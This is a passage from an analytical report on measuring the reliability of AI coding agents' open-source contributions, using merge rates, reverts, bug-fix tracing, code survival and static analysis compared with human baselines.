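Cognition reports scores for models but not for human contributors. People would probably not score close to 100%, even though maintainers wrote the criteria. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition's audits often found missed edge cases in the merged code, and in one project an agent found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Some of the original human changes would therefore probably fail a blocker and score zero.

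Cognition could easily find out by running the merged pull requests through its own grader. This would give forecasters a human baseline for comparing agents, which none of the scores in the table provides. Without it, they can't tell whether a score of 45.5% is far below a regular contributor's or close to it.

METR's 68% acceptance rate is the closest thing to a human baseline, but it comes from small fixes, averaging about 17 changed lines, that people had already revised after review. A fairer test would compare first attempts by agents and people. GitHub usually keeps earlier versions of a pull request, so researchers could collect what regular contributors submitted before anyone commented, give agents the same recent issues, and have maintainers review both sets blind. The sample could be fairly small because maintainers refuse changes far more often than they revert them. With an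 acceptance rate of 68% and a margin of ten points, the formula used earlier for reverts gives about 270 patches per group.

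## Reading merge records from live projects

Blind reviews of agents' changes by maintainers give clean evidence, but only for a few hundred patches at a time. GitHub's public records cover millions of pull requests. Researchers most often use them to calculate the merge rate, the share of pull requests that projects accept, but forecasters can easily misread it.

A GitHub pull request is open, merged, or closed without merging, and the record often gives no reason. A merge means that someone with write access, or a bot acting for them, added the change to the project. That person may have read every line, or may have prompted the agent a few minutes earlier. A closed pull request may contain a bug, duplicate another one, or have sat unread until a bot closed it. Researchers also treat open pull requests differently. Some calculate the merge rate as a share of all pull requests, and others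 as a share of only those merged or closed, which gives a higher rate.

### The AIDev dataset

Most published merge rates for agents come from AIDev, the dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests used in the earlier comparison with commit records. Most of the studies below use only its curated set of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reports that only these include review comments, code changes and event histories. The whole dataset covers agents that are now more than a year old.

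Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that projects had merged 24,014 of the 33,596, or 71.48%. The table breaks this down by agent and by the three most common task types.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged, all tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 92% | 81% | 82% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 74% | 60% | 68% |
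| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 75% | 57% | 57% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 71% | 54% | 43% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 61% | 38% | 42% |
| All five | 33,596 | 71.5% | 84% | 71% | 65% |

Projects merged documentation more often than features for every agent, so that difference is reliable. The six-point lead of features over bug fixes is unreliable, because projects merged fixes at least as often as features from every agent except Devin. Features lead overall because Codex, whose pull requests projects merged most often, wrote 69% of the features and 54% of the fixes, according to the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

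Codex supplies 65% of the pull requests in the set, and without it the overall merge rate drops from 71% to 51%. That doesn't prove that Codex wrote better code, because Codex opens pull requests from the developer's own account, so the developer can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Copilot and Devin open them from bot accounts, and a crashed session can leave an empty pull request in public.

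A few repositories also dominate the curated set. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) drew 19,403 pull requests from it, 39.3% of them from one repository, mochilang/mochi. That repository therefore supplies more than a fifth of the curated set, so its practices affect every pooled rate.

### Human merge rates in the same projects

An agent's merge rate means little without the human rate from the same projects. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 174,567 human pull requests from 2,134 of the curated repositories over the same period and excluded those still open. The projects had merged 82.7% of the human pull requests and 74.2% of the agent ones. The agent rate is higher than 71.5% only because open pull requests are excluded.

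They also divided people by how much of the project's code each had written before the first agent pull request arrived, using Git's record of who last changed each line. The agent column below covers only pull requests from people's accounts. The rate for pull requests from bot accounts was 55.3%.

| Submitter's earlier share of the code | Human pull requests merged | Agent pull requests merged |
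|---|---|---|
| Top half of code owners | 89.7% | 73.2% |
| Lower half of code owners | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| None | 78.4% | 84.8% |
| All | 82.7% | 81.1% |

The bottom row appears near parity because it averages two gaps in opposite directions. Code owners did about 16 points worse with agents in the top half, and people with no earlier code did six points better.

The second result is suspicious. Projects merged those agent pull requests after an average of just over four hours, and 87% of the merged ones drew no comment or review from anyone else, which is unusual for pull requests from strangers. Gao and colleagues suggest that these may be easy tasks. They also did not link usernames belonging to the same person, and a new project has no old code for anyone to own, so many of these supposed outsiders were probably insiders.

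Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, used GitHub's labels for a person's relationship to a project. Owners or members of the repository launched 43.8% of the agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of the human ones. People with no formal link launched only 3.7% of the agent pull requests, though this may miss some newcomers, because GitHub's contributor label can also cover people whose code a project has just merged. AIDev therefore mostly describes developers using agents in projects where they already have some standing.

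Many of these merges involved little judgment by anyone. Russo found that projects merged 57.7% of the accepted agent pull requests in the curated set within six minutes. Cynthia and colleagues found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* reports on a study by Raida and Hou, in which a single developer reviewed and corrected the agent's work in 78.9% of 25,264 pull requests. Projects merged 81.2% of those, about the same as the 80.3% they merged when several people were involved.

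Russo also found a timing problem that affects any such comparison. AIDev recorded the agents' outcomes in July 2025, but Russo collected the human outcomes in June 2026, so people's pull requests had eleven more months to get a decision. With the July cutoff applied to both groups, 8.1% of the decided human pull requests counted as still open. Gao and colleagues report no such cutoff. In their data, refusals took far longer than merges, so late decisions probably lowered their human merge rate. The true gap between people and agents may therefore be a little wider than 8.5 points.

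The choice of project also affects rejection more for agents' pull requests than for people's. After allowing for change size and project characteristics, Russo attributed 27% of the variation in whether agents' pull requests were rejected to differences between projects, compared with 13% for human pull requests. Adding a few agent-friendly projects to a sample can therefore change the agents' rejection rate substantially while barely affecting the human rate.

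### Four rejection rates from one set of bug fixes

*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) reports that projects rejected 46.41% of agents' fixes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) reports that 26.1% closed without merging. Both papers used the bug fixes in AIDev's curated set, but Abujadallah and colleagues excluded open pull requests, and they excluded Codex because they could not tell what it had contributed to each fix. Both figures can be calculated exactly from Alam and colleagues' counts for each agent.

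| Fixes counted | Closed unmerged | Total | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agents, including open pull requests | 2,113 | 8,106 | 26.1% |
| All five agents, decided only | 2,113 | 7,380 | 28.6% |
| Without Codex, including open pull requests | 1,497 | 3,768 | 39.7% |
| Without Codex, decided only | 1,497 | 3,225 | 46.4% |

All four figures are correct. Leaving out Codex raises the rate far more than leaving out open pull requests does. A forecaster who compared 26% from one paper with 46% from the other would wrongly infer a collapse.

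Merge rates also vary with the popularity threshold. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) kept only projects with at least 500 stars, which had merged 6,774 of 11,048 decided agent pull requests, or 61.3%, compared with 74.2% at the 100-star threshold. If both studies used the same release of AIDev, the projects between the two thresholds merged about 81%. The meaning of the label "AIDev-pop" also varies between papers. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) uses it for 7,122 pull requests from projects above 500 stars, while later papers use it for the 33,596 from projects above 100.

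### Why pull requests close unmerged

A merge rate doesn't measure reliability directly, because many pull requests are rejected for reasons other than faulty code. Ehsani and colleagues read 600 rejected agent pull requests, spread across the five agents, and assigned each a main reason. No person had meaningfully engaged with 38% of them, and 23% duplicated other work. Faults in the code, mostly failed automated checks, accounted for 22%.

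Alam and colleagues found a higher share for bug fixes. Of 326 fixes that closed unmerged, 126 (39%) failed tests, were wrong or incomplete, or broke the build or deployment. Another 22% closed because a different pull request had solved the problem. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for almost half of their 306 rejected fixes, and counted failed checks in only 7%. Codex explains much of that difference, since it produced 50 of the 59 test failures in Alam and colleagues' sample.

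Multiplying the 39% by the 26.1% that closed unmerged suggests that about 10% of all bug fixes by agents closed because of a technical fault. That figure includes only faults that somebody noticed.

Developers also use agents in ways that lower the merge rate without making the code less reliable. Running an agent takes little effort, so a developer can have three agents fix the same bug and merge only the best result. The merge rate for that bug is 33% even if all three fixes are correct. People rarely submit several versions of a fix they wrote by hand, because each version takes much more work. This difference may explain part of the 16-point gap among code owners, who have good reason to experiment in their own projects.

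### Pull requests from strangers

AIDev gives forecasters little information about the unsolicited pull requests that now fill some maintainers' queues. Maintainers often rename or tag the ones they consider worthless, so Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, actively maintained repositories for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label. Removing 173 false matches left 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026.

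Projects had closed 1,748 of these (97.9%) without merging them and had merged 11. The other 27 were still open. Half of the rejections came within about six and a half hours. The monthly count rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed close to that level through July.

The 98% figure follows almost automatically from how the sample was selected, because maintainers mostly apply the slop label to pull requests they have decided to refuse. It doesn't measure how often strangers' AI-written code is acceptable. Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged pull requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's transformers library and a Python tool called click, accounted for about 42% of those pull requests. The counts are minimums because they leave out projects that use other words or close pull requests without a label.

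The maintainers' stated reasons are a poor guide to code quality as well. They gave no reason for 439 of the pull requests, cited the project's AI policy for 141, and said only that the code looked AI-generated for 117, while 64 had a fix that didn't solve the problem and 42 failed to build. The typical flagged pull request had one commit and changed two files, the same as the typical pull request in a study from before AI coding tools that Raskin and colleagues use as a baseline. Projects in that study merged 84.73% of pull requests.

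Records of first-time contributors give a better estimate of the merge rate for strangers. For *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit (2026) used Claude to collect about 143,000 outside pull requests to 18 open-source AI projects. Over their whole histories, the projects merged 52.5% of contributors' first pull requests that got a decision. In 2026 the rate was below half at almost all of them. LangChain's rate fell from a historical 55.8% to 7.1%, and transformers' fell from 59.8% to 35.8%, but the rate at diffusers, another Hugging Face library, barely changed.

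This is one person's analysis, and it doesn't separate AI-written code from human code. The two projects with the most outside pull requests had the smallest declines, which doesn't fit well with the explanation that projects are refusing a flood of AI submissions. The figures also leave out unanswered pull requests. Ollama, a tool for running language models, merged 16% of the decided first pull requests of 2026, but 71% had no decision, so it had merged fewer than 5% of all of them.

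Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, projected the trends of 2023 and 2024 into 2025 for 294 widely used projects of all kinds and compared the projection with what happened. People who contributed only once to a project had a merge rate 18.18% below the projection, or about nine percentage points. The merge rate was 3.45% below the projection for recurring contributors and 1.06% below for all contributors together.

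Those three results are inconsistent. An overall rate can fall by less than both groups' rates only if the mix shifts towards the group with the higher rate, but the two groups' volumes grew by almost the same proportion. The inconsistency probably comes from projecting each series separately, so the exact sizes deserve little trust. The study also attributes everything unusual about 2025 to AI without identifying any AI-written pull requests. Still, newcomers' chances have worsened in both the study and dparkmit's figures, and Afroz and colleagues found a much smaller drop for regulars.

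### How the overall rate can fall while every group improves

As an invented example, suppose that agents open 1,000 pull requests in one year and 2,500 in the next, and that nearly all of the growth comes from people the maintainers don't know.

| Who launched the agent | First year: opened | First year: merged | Second year: opened | Second year: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers in their own projects | 800 | 680 (85%) | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |
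| Strangers | 200 | 60 (30%) | 1,500 | 600 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 2,500 | 1,500 (60%) |

Both groups do better in the second year, yet the overall rate drops by 14 points. If *s* is the strangers' share of pull requests, *r* their merge rate and *q* the merge rate of developers in their own projects, then

overall rate = *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

In the example, *s* rises from 20% to 60%, which outweighs the gains in *r* and *q*. Keeping *s* fixed removes this effect. With the first year's mix, the second year's rate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 90%, or 80%, a rise of six points. With the second year's mix, the rate rises eight points, from 52% to 60%. Because the choice of mix changes the size of the improvement, a forecaster should choose the weights before seeing the results.

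The same arithmetic can also make agents look better than they are. If a project turns strangers away and its own developers run more agents, *s* falls and the overall rate rises, even if the agents haven't improved.

### Projects are changing their rules

A merge rate also depends on which pull requests projects are willing to consider, and that has changed quickly during 2026. In June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced the cap described earlier for single repositories. In August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced its extension to whole organisations. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but pull requests by a person's agents do, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests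 a month in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million.

People who have reached the cap must close one pull request before opening another. This lowers the merge rate by adding closures that no maintainer decided on. But the cap also makes people pick their best work, which should improve submissions and raise the rate. GitHub also plans to let administrators archive low-quality pull requests and hide them from the main list. If researchers can't see the archived ones, those refusals will drop out of the record and the measured merge rate will rise. Some rejected pull requests are already inaccessible. Ehsani and colleagues could no longer open 38 of the 600 in their sample.

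Some projects no longer accept outside code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Flue, a framework for building agents, which automatically closes every external pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion. In a merge dataset, each closed request counts as a rejection, even if the team later builds the feature. Vercel, a web-hosting company, instead set up its own agents to deal with a backlog of almost 800 pull requests in its AI SDK, a library for adding AI to applications. Four weeks later, the agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests.

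Written rules on AI are becoming more common, though the two samples here aren't directly comparable. In mid-2025, Russo found that only 7 of 316 repositories had a rule about agents' contributions. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers in which about a third of projects had a formal policy allowing AI-assisted work and one in ten banned it. Under a ban, maintainers refuse every disclosed agent pull request, so contributors have a reason to hide their use of AI. About one in five contributors in the survey never mentions AI use.

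Respondents also estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low quality or AI-generated, and close to one in three at projects with more than 50 contributors. These estimates can't be used as a failure rate for AI code, because the question counts low-quality code together with AI code of any quality. They are better evidence of workload, and maintainers of the large projects ranked burnout above code quality as a concern.

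Maintainers are less hostile to AI code than the slop study might suggest. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and many other cloud projects, found that very few maintainers automatically reject pull requests they suspect of being AI-written, and more than a quarter prefer to ask the contributor to improve the code. Maintainers are much less patient with submissions that look careless. Afroz and colleagues surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 71% said they would probably close pull requests with obvious warning signs, such as drastic rewrites, without reviewing them.

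### DataFusion and SwiftTerm

*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled from June to October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb thinks that most of the new pull requests came from short prompts, with little or no human review before submission.

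Lamb had always felt that people who made the effort to contribute deserved a proper review, but he could no longer provide one. DataFusion now limits people without write access to three open non-draft pull requests and asks agents to submit only under meaningful human oversight. Its maintainers use a script to identify unusually prolific authors, and they close those authors' pull requests much sooner if review comments go unanswered or the replies are clearly unedited agent output. These changes should lower the merge rate, whether or not the agents' code has changed.

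Other habits push it up. Lamb has noticed maintainers approving pull requests apparently because a coding agent had approved them, and he now rechecks approved ones before they are merged. One of these shrank from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 before the project merged it. He still sees plenty of AI code that is correct but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom, although he points out that people's pull requests often do the same.

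At SwiftTerm, most pull requests also involve AI, but de Icaza welcomes them and has seen the fixes improve over the past year. He pays for the AI review tools himself, and if someone disappears after submitting a fix for a critical bug, he cleans up the branch and merges it. Merges can therefore include his own work, but they still count toward the merge rate of the contributor's agent.

Both maintainers are dealing with the agents of late 2026, so model quality probably explains little of the contrast. The senders differ more, since SwiftTerm's pull requests come from people who use the library and want something fixed, while DataFusion also gets them from accounts that submit to more than 20 repositories in a month. SwiftTerm's experience is better evidence of what agents can do for someone who cares about the result, and DataFusion's of what a large project should expect from unsolicited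 pull requests.

### Merge rates that a forecaster can use

The most useful merge statistic is the gap between agents' and people's merge rates within the same projects. The comparison should match submitters and tasks, so that regular contributors using agents are compared with regular contributors who don't, and newcomers with newcomers. Both groups' pull requests should date from the same months and have had the same time to reach a decision. Calculating the gap for each project and then averaging the gaps keeps one repository from dominating the result. The mix of submitters and tasks should stay the same from one period to the next.

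When the person who launched an agent merges its code within minutes and without review, nobody else has judged the code, so that merge belongs in a separate count. Projects had merged 42.4% of Copilot's bug fixes when AIDev's records ended, but 21.8% were still open, so the final merge rate could be anywhere from 42% to 64%. Reporting both limits is more honest than choosing whether to count open pull requests in the denominator, and following each pull request for at least 90 days would narrow the range.

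This comparison needs far fewer changes than one based on reverts. If projects merge 83% of human pull requests and the margin is five points, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 700 pull requests per group. Because projects differ so much in how they treat agents, each group's pull requests should come from many projects.

Gao and colleagues' figures come closest to this design but cover only mid-2025. For established code owners, they show acceptance rates of 73% for agents and 90% for people, though part of the gap may reflect discarded experiments. A single period can't show a trend, so a forecaster would have to repeat the comparison on records from 2026. That would measure how quickly agents are gaining maintainers' acceptance, not how rarely their code fails after merging.

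Merge records can also supply part of a stricter failure rate, which counts both the changes refused for technical faults and the merged changes that fail later, as a share of everything an agent submits. Projects refused about 10% of the bug fixes in AIDev for technical faults. They merged 65%, and if they later reverted 1.4% of those, roughly the rate that Khosravani and Mockus measured for OpenHands commits, the reverted fixes would add only 0.9 points. Refusals would then make up more than 90% of the total. Estimating when agents will match people on this measure requires the same breakdown for human pull requests, but the three studies that classified reasons for rejection covered only agents.

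## Following AI-written code after it is merged

In the last calculation, refusals made up more than 90% of the failures among agents' bug fixes, because a merged fix counted as faulty only if someone later reverted it. That undercounts the faults that get past review, many of which are latent, remaining in the code until somebody runs into them. Researchers look for four signs of a latent fault: reverts, later bug fixes traced back to the change, lines that someone soon rewrites or deletes, and warnings from programs that inspect code without running it.

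### Reverts

When a developer undoes a commit with `git revert`, the new commit's message names the original commit unless the developer edits the message. Researchers compute a revert rate by searching for these messages, matching each one to the commit it names, and dividing the number of reverted commits by the total number of commits. The search misses changes that developers undo by hand.

In their census of agent traces, Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. The gap was wider for Aider, at 0.17% against 0.90% for humans. OpenHands was the only agent whose commits were reverted more often than human ones. Khosravani and Mockus suggest this is because people often use it to start new projects, where commits are more experimental. Of 28 sampled projects with OpenHands commits, 19 had adopted it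 within 30 days of their creation.

The census does not match commits by difficulty, and developers choose which changes to give an agent. That choice alone could produce a gap of this size. In a hypothetical project, people get 1% of easy changes and 5% of hard ones wrong, and half of their changes are hard, so their overall failure rate is 3%. An agent gets 1.5% of easy changes and 7.5% of hard ones wrong, but only a tenth of its changes are hard, so its overall failure rate is 2.1%. That is 30% lower than the rate for people, even though the agent fails 50% more often on both easy and hard changes.

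### Tracing a bug fix to the change that caused it

Bug-fix tracing, or the SZZ method, starts from commits that fix bugs, which researchers usually find by searching commit messages for words such as "fix". For each fix, they list the existing lines it changed or deleted. They then run `git blame` on the version just before the fix to find the commit that last touched each of those lines, and treat those commits as the source of the bug.

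Suppose a function called `average` divides a total by a number of items, and crashes when there are no items.

| Date | Author | What the commit does | The line afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | A person | Adds the function | `return total / count` |
| May | An agent | Renames a variable | `return total / n` |
| July | A person | Fixes the crash | `return total / n if n else 0` |

The July fix changed one existing line, and `git blame` shows that the agent's May commit was the last to change it. But the agent only renamed a variable, and the crash dates from March. If the fix had instead added `if n == 0: return 0` on a new line above the old one, it would have changed no existing line, and the method would have found no source for the crash. If the July commit had also reworded an unrelated error message, the method would have blamed the author of that message too.

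The method would also fail on the pytest episode, but for a different reason. bbrown1867 made the final repair in the plugin, so tracing it leads to whoever last edited those lines of the plugin, not to the pytest commit that set off the failures.

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) collects estimates of how common these errors are. Up to 15% of bug fixes include unrelated changes. Refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does, account for 19.9% of the lines that bug fixes remove. Line-by-line blame identifies the right commit 75% to 91% of the time. In a widely cited comparison of programming languages, 36% of the commits that keyword searches labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. These errors can also favour one group over the other, because the group that does more renaming and tidying gets more of the blame.

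Khosravani and Mockus used a coarser version. For each human bug fix, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided each agent's share of these previous commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means that the agent's commits came just before human bug fixes less often than its share of all commits would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

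The two researchers call this their weakest evidence, because their archive is missing 15% to 46% of the commits made after the period they examined, so the previous commit in the data is often not the actual previous commit. They compared their shortcut with line-by-line tracing on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person was responsible. But line-by-line tracing attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an agent, so a method that always answered "person" would have agreed almost as often.

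The ratio can also fall below 1 when agents are no more reliable than people. In a hypothetical project, people make all 100 commits in the first year, then an agent makes 80 and people make 20 in the second. If one in five human commits is a bug fix, people make 20 fixes in the first year and four in the second. If agent and human commits are equally likely to come before a fix, agent commits come before about 3.2 of the four fixes in the second year. That is 13% of all 24 human fixes, while the agent wrote 40% of all commits, so the ratio is 0.33. The agent looks more reliable than people only because people made most of their fixes before it arrived. Since the census divides by the agent's overall share of a project's commits, its ratios could include some of this effect. They also leave out every bug that an agent fixed itself.

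### Churn and survival

Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, calculate three rates for a commit:

survival rate = added lines that are still unchanged / all added lines

churn rate = lines that later commits add or change in the same files / all changed lines

deletion rate = lines that later commits delete / all changed lines

Researchers sampled 1,560 commits from merged pull requests by each of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules) and the same number by people. The pull requests date from June to August 2025. The researchers checked the code three days, one week and three weeks after each commit. At every interval, human commits were more likely than any agent's to have kept all their lines, and nearly half of the human commits were still intact after three days. Agents' commits also had higher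 churn and deletion rates.

The differences were statistically significant but small. For survival, the effect size was between 0.05 and 0.14 in favour of human commits. The effect size is the chance that a random human commit does better than a random agent commit, minus the chance that it does worse, so 0 means no difference and 1 means the human commit always does better.

Requiring every line to survive also puts large changes at a disadvantage. The typical human pull request in the dataset changed about 60 lines, and the typical Claude Code one changed 376. If each added line independently had a 0.5% chance of being edited, a 60-line addition would stay intact 74% of the time and a 376-line addition only 15% of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Codex's changes were about as small as people's and still survived less often. The measurement also starts at the first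 commit in the pull request, before any review, so some of the churn may be revisions that reviewers asked for.

Popescu and colleagues found that Claude Code's churn was especially high, but a different formula reverses that result. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Kraishan that counts the commits made to a pull request's most-changed file over the next 90 days and divides by the number of lines the pull request changed. Claude Code had the lowest churn in that study, well below people's. As with reverts per line, dividing by size favours large changes. For example, two follow-up commits amount to 3.3 per hundred lines after a 60-line pull request and 0.5 after a 376-line one.

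Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, measures how long each line lasts and accounts for lines that nobody has changed by the end of the study. Its main result is a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.8 for agents' lines against people's would mean that, at any given time, developers modify the agents' surviving lines at a rate 20% lower than people's.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories for at least five months, until the end of 2025. Within the same repository, agents' lines lasted longer than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. The advantage came mainly from Copilot and Codex, and Devin's lines lasted about as long as people's.

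That result depends on giving each pull request equal weight. The researchers give the example of a repository where one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Developers have then modified 91% of the lines but only 1% of the pull requests. When every line in the real data counted equally, the agents' advantage was no longer significant. Third-party code copied into a project also distorts the comparison. It made up 34.1% of the human lines and under 4% of the agents' lines, and including it raised the share of human lines that developers had modified from 30.1% to 50.3%.

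In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers ran 88 analyses of these pull requests, each with a different combination of measurement choices. For the mostly Copilot group, the choices changed the size of the advantage but almost never its direction. For Devin, 22 analyses compared code across repositories. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of them showed that developers modified Devin's lines sooner than human ones. But one commit can reformat thousands of lines at once. After allowing for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than the researchers got by shuffling the labels at random.

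Even if survival were measured perfectly, it would be a weak indicator of faults, because developers also change sound code to add features or keep up with other software. In *Will It Survive?*, 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 32.5% of those that modified human code. Classifying these commits is also error-prone. One version of the keyword search counted any message containing "auth" as security work, so it matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

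### Warnings from static analysis

Static-analysis tools, such as the CodeQL scanner that Mao and colleagues used, report each line that breaks one of their rules. Researchers can run them as soon as the code is written, without waiting for bugs to appear. But many warnings concern code that works and is merely untidy or risky to change.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects. They gave each function's description and first line to three AI models, which wrote their own versions. The researchers then checked all the code with standard tools for each language and sorted the warnings into shared categories of defect.

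The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 in Python and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Warnings about human code were mostly of the kind that builds up in mature codebases, while warnings about AI code were simpler and more repetitive, such as unused function parameters.

Some of this probably comes from the experiment's design, because the models never saw the rest of the project. A function in a real project picks up special cases over the years, and a new draft based on its description will lack many of them, so the shorter code may do less. A model that had to keep the human function's parameters but wrote a simpler body would also leave some of them unused. The AI code scored higher on a standard maintainability index, but the researchers discount this because the index rises automatically as functions get shorter.

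Most of the models were also old, including the one behind the original ChatGPT. The researchers tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and the tools flagged defects in about two-thirds of its answers. They had chosen tasks that tend to produce warnings, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary code. The lower alert rate that Mao and colleagues found for AI code in live repositories is more useful for forecasting, although it has the same weakness as any per-line rate.

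### Bug fixes compared within the same projects

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of defects in recent open-source code. Xia and Miller tracked every line added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and compared agents' lines only with human lines from the same repository. Developers changed or removed both kinds of line at similar rates (hazard ratio 1.11, 95% range 0.85 to 1.45), but they changed agents' lines to fix bugs at a 51% higher rate. Reverts and security fixes were also more frequent for agents' lines, but chance could explain these differences.

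Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each pull request in 218 repositories was followed within 30 days by a verified bug fix to the same file. The odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agents' would.

The two studies found gaps of similar size with different methods, but Xia and Miller's result is less secure. When Rahman and colleagues applied the same design to their own data, the finding of extra bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. They measured how well several classifiers agreed with human labels, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword rules scored 0.38, while language models scored 0.69 to 0.72, which is about how well two people agree with each other. Xia and Miller used rules and turned to a language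 model only for ambiguous commits. Agents also write longer commit messages, so a keyword search is more likely to find a word like "fix" in them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had people and a language model verify the fixes, so their result is less vulnerable to this problem.

The agent-written code that projects merged in 2025 and early 2026 therefore probably needed more repairs than human code in the same projects, perhaps 50% more. But neither study assigned tasks at random, so differences in the kind of work could account for part of the gap.

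### A company that doubled its output

Evidence from outside open source is more favourable to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-written.

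Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work also fell slightly, though it should have risen if the missing reviews had been stopping many serious faults. The study estimates that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was opening 1.8 times as many pull requests as before adopting AI but only 1.4 times as many reverts.

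That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But it doesn't show how AI-written changes compare with human ones, because the researchers counted reverts without linking each one to the change it undid.

The follow-up test described earlier makes that comparison, with new features as a placebo, since a faulty change should not cause anyone to write them. It left a gap in bug fixes of only 0.3 percentage points within a week and 0.6 points within two weeks, neither statistically significant. But the test could easily miss a real difference, because authors opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week of 45.5% of their pull requests, mostly for reasons unconnected with the earlier change. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies a 95% range of roughly −1.8 to +2.4 points for the one-week gap, so the study could have missed an increase in faulty changes from, say, 2% to 4%. It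 also did not count fixes that colleagues made.

### Errors that never reach a commit

Agents also correct some mistakes before committing, and version history doesn't record these. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude models wrote, with no human-written code or tests. He searched the full session transcripts for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something, and the test then passed. He excluded cases where the agent had broken the code on purpose to check that a test would fail.

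In 15 of 105 code-generation events (14.3%), the agent made a real error and corrected it before committing. In eight of these, only the new test was wrong. In three others, the agent's change was correct, but it had not updated the older tests and scripts that depended on it. The other four (3.8% of all events) involved a fault in the program itself, and with so few events the true rate could be from about 1.5% to 9%.

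Both figures count errors that the tests caught, and the transcripts can't show the ones the tests missed, so neither figure is a failure rate for finished code. There is also no human rate to compare them with, because nobody keeps similar records of the mistakes people correct. The study shows that the reliability of the finished code depends heavily on the tests, which the same AI wrote. With a weaker test suite, an agent would have committed code containing some of these errors.

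### Why the results disagree

| Study | What it counts | Follow-up | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Reverted commits | Until the archive's cut-off | 32% lower for Claude Code, 82% lower for Aider, 34% higher for OpenHands |
| Popescu and colleagues | Lines rewritten or deleted | Three weeks | Higher for all five agents, by a small margin |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines modified for any reason | At least five months | 17% lower, or no clear difference, depending on weighting |
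| Xia and Miller | Lines changed by bug fixes | Up to a year | 51% higher |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that needed a fix | 30 days | Odds 62% higher |
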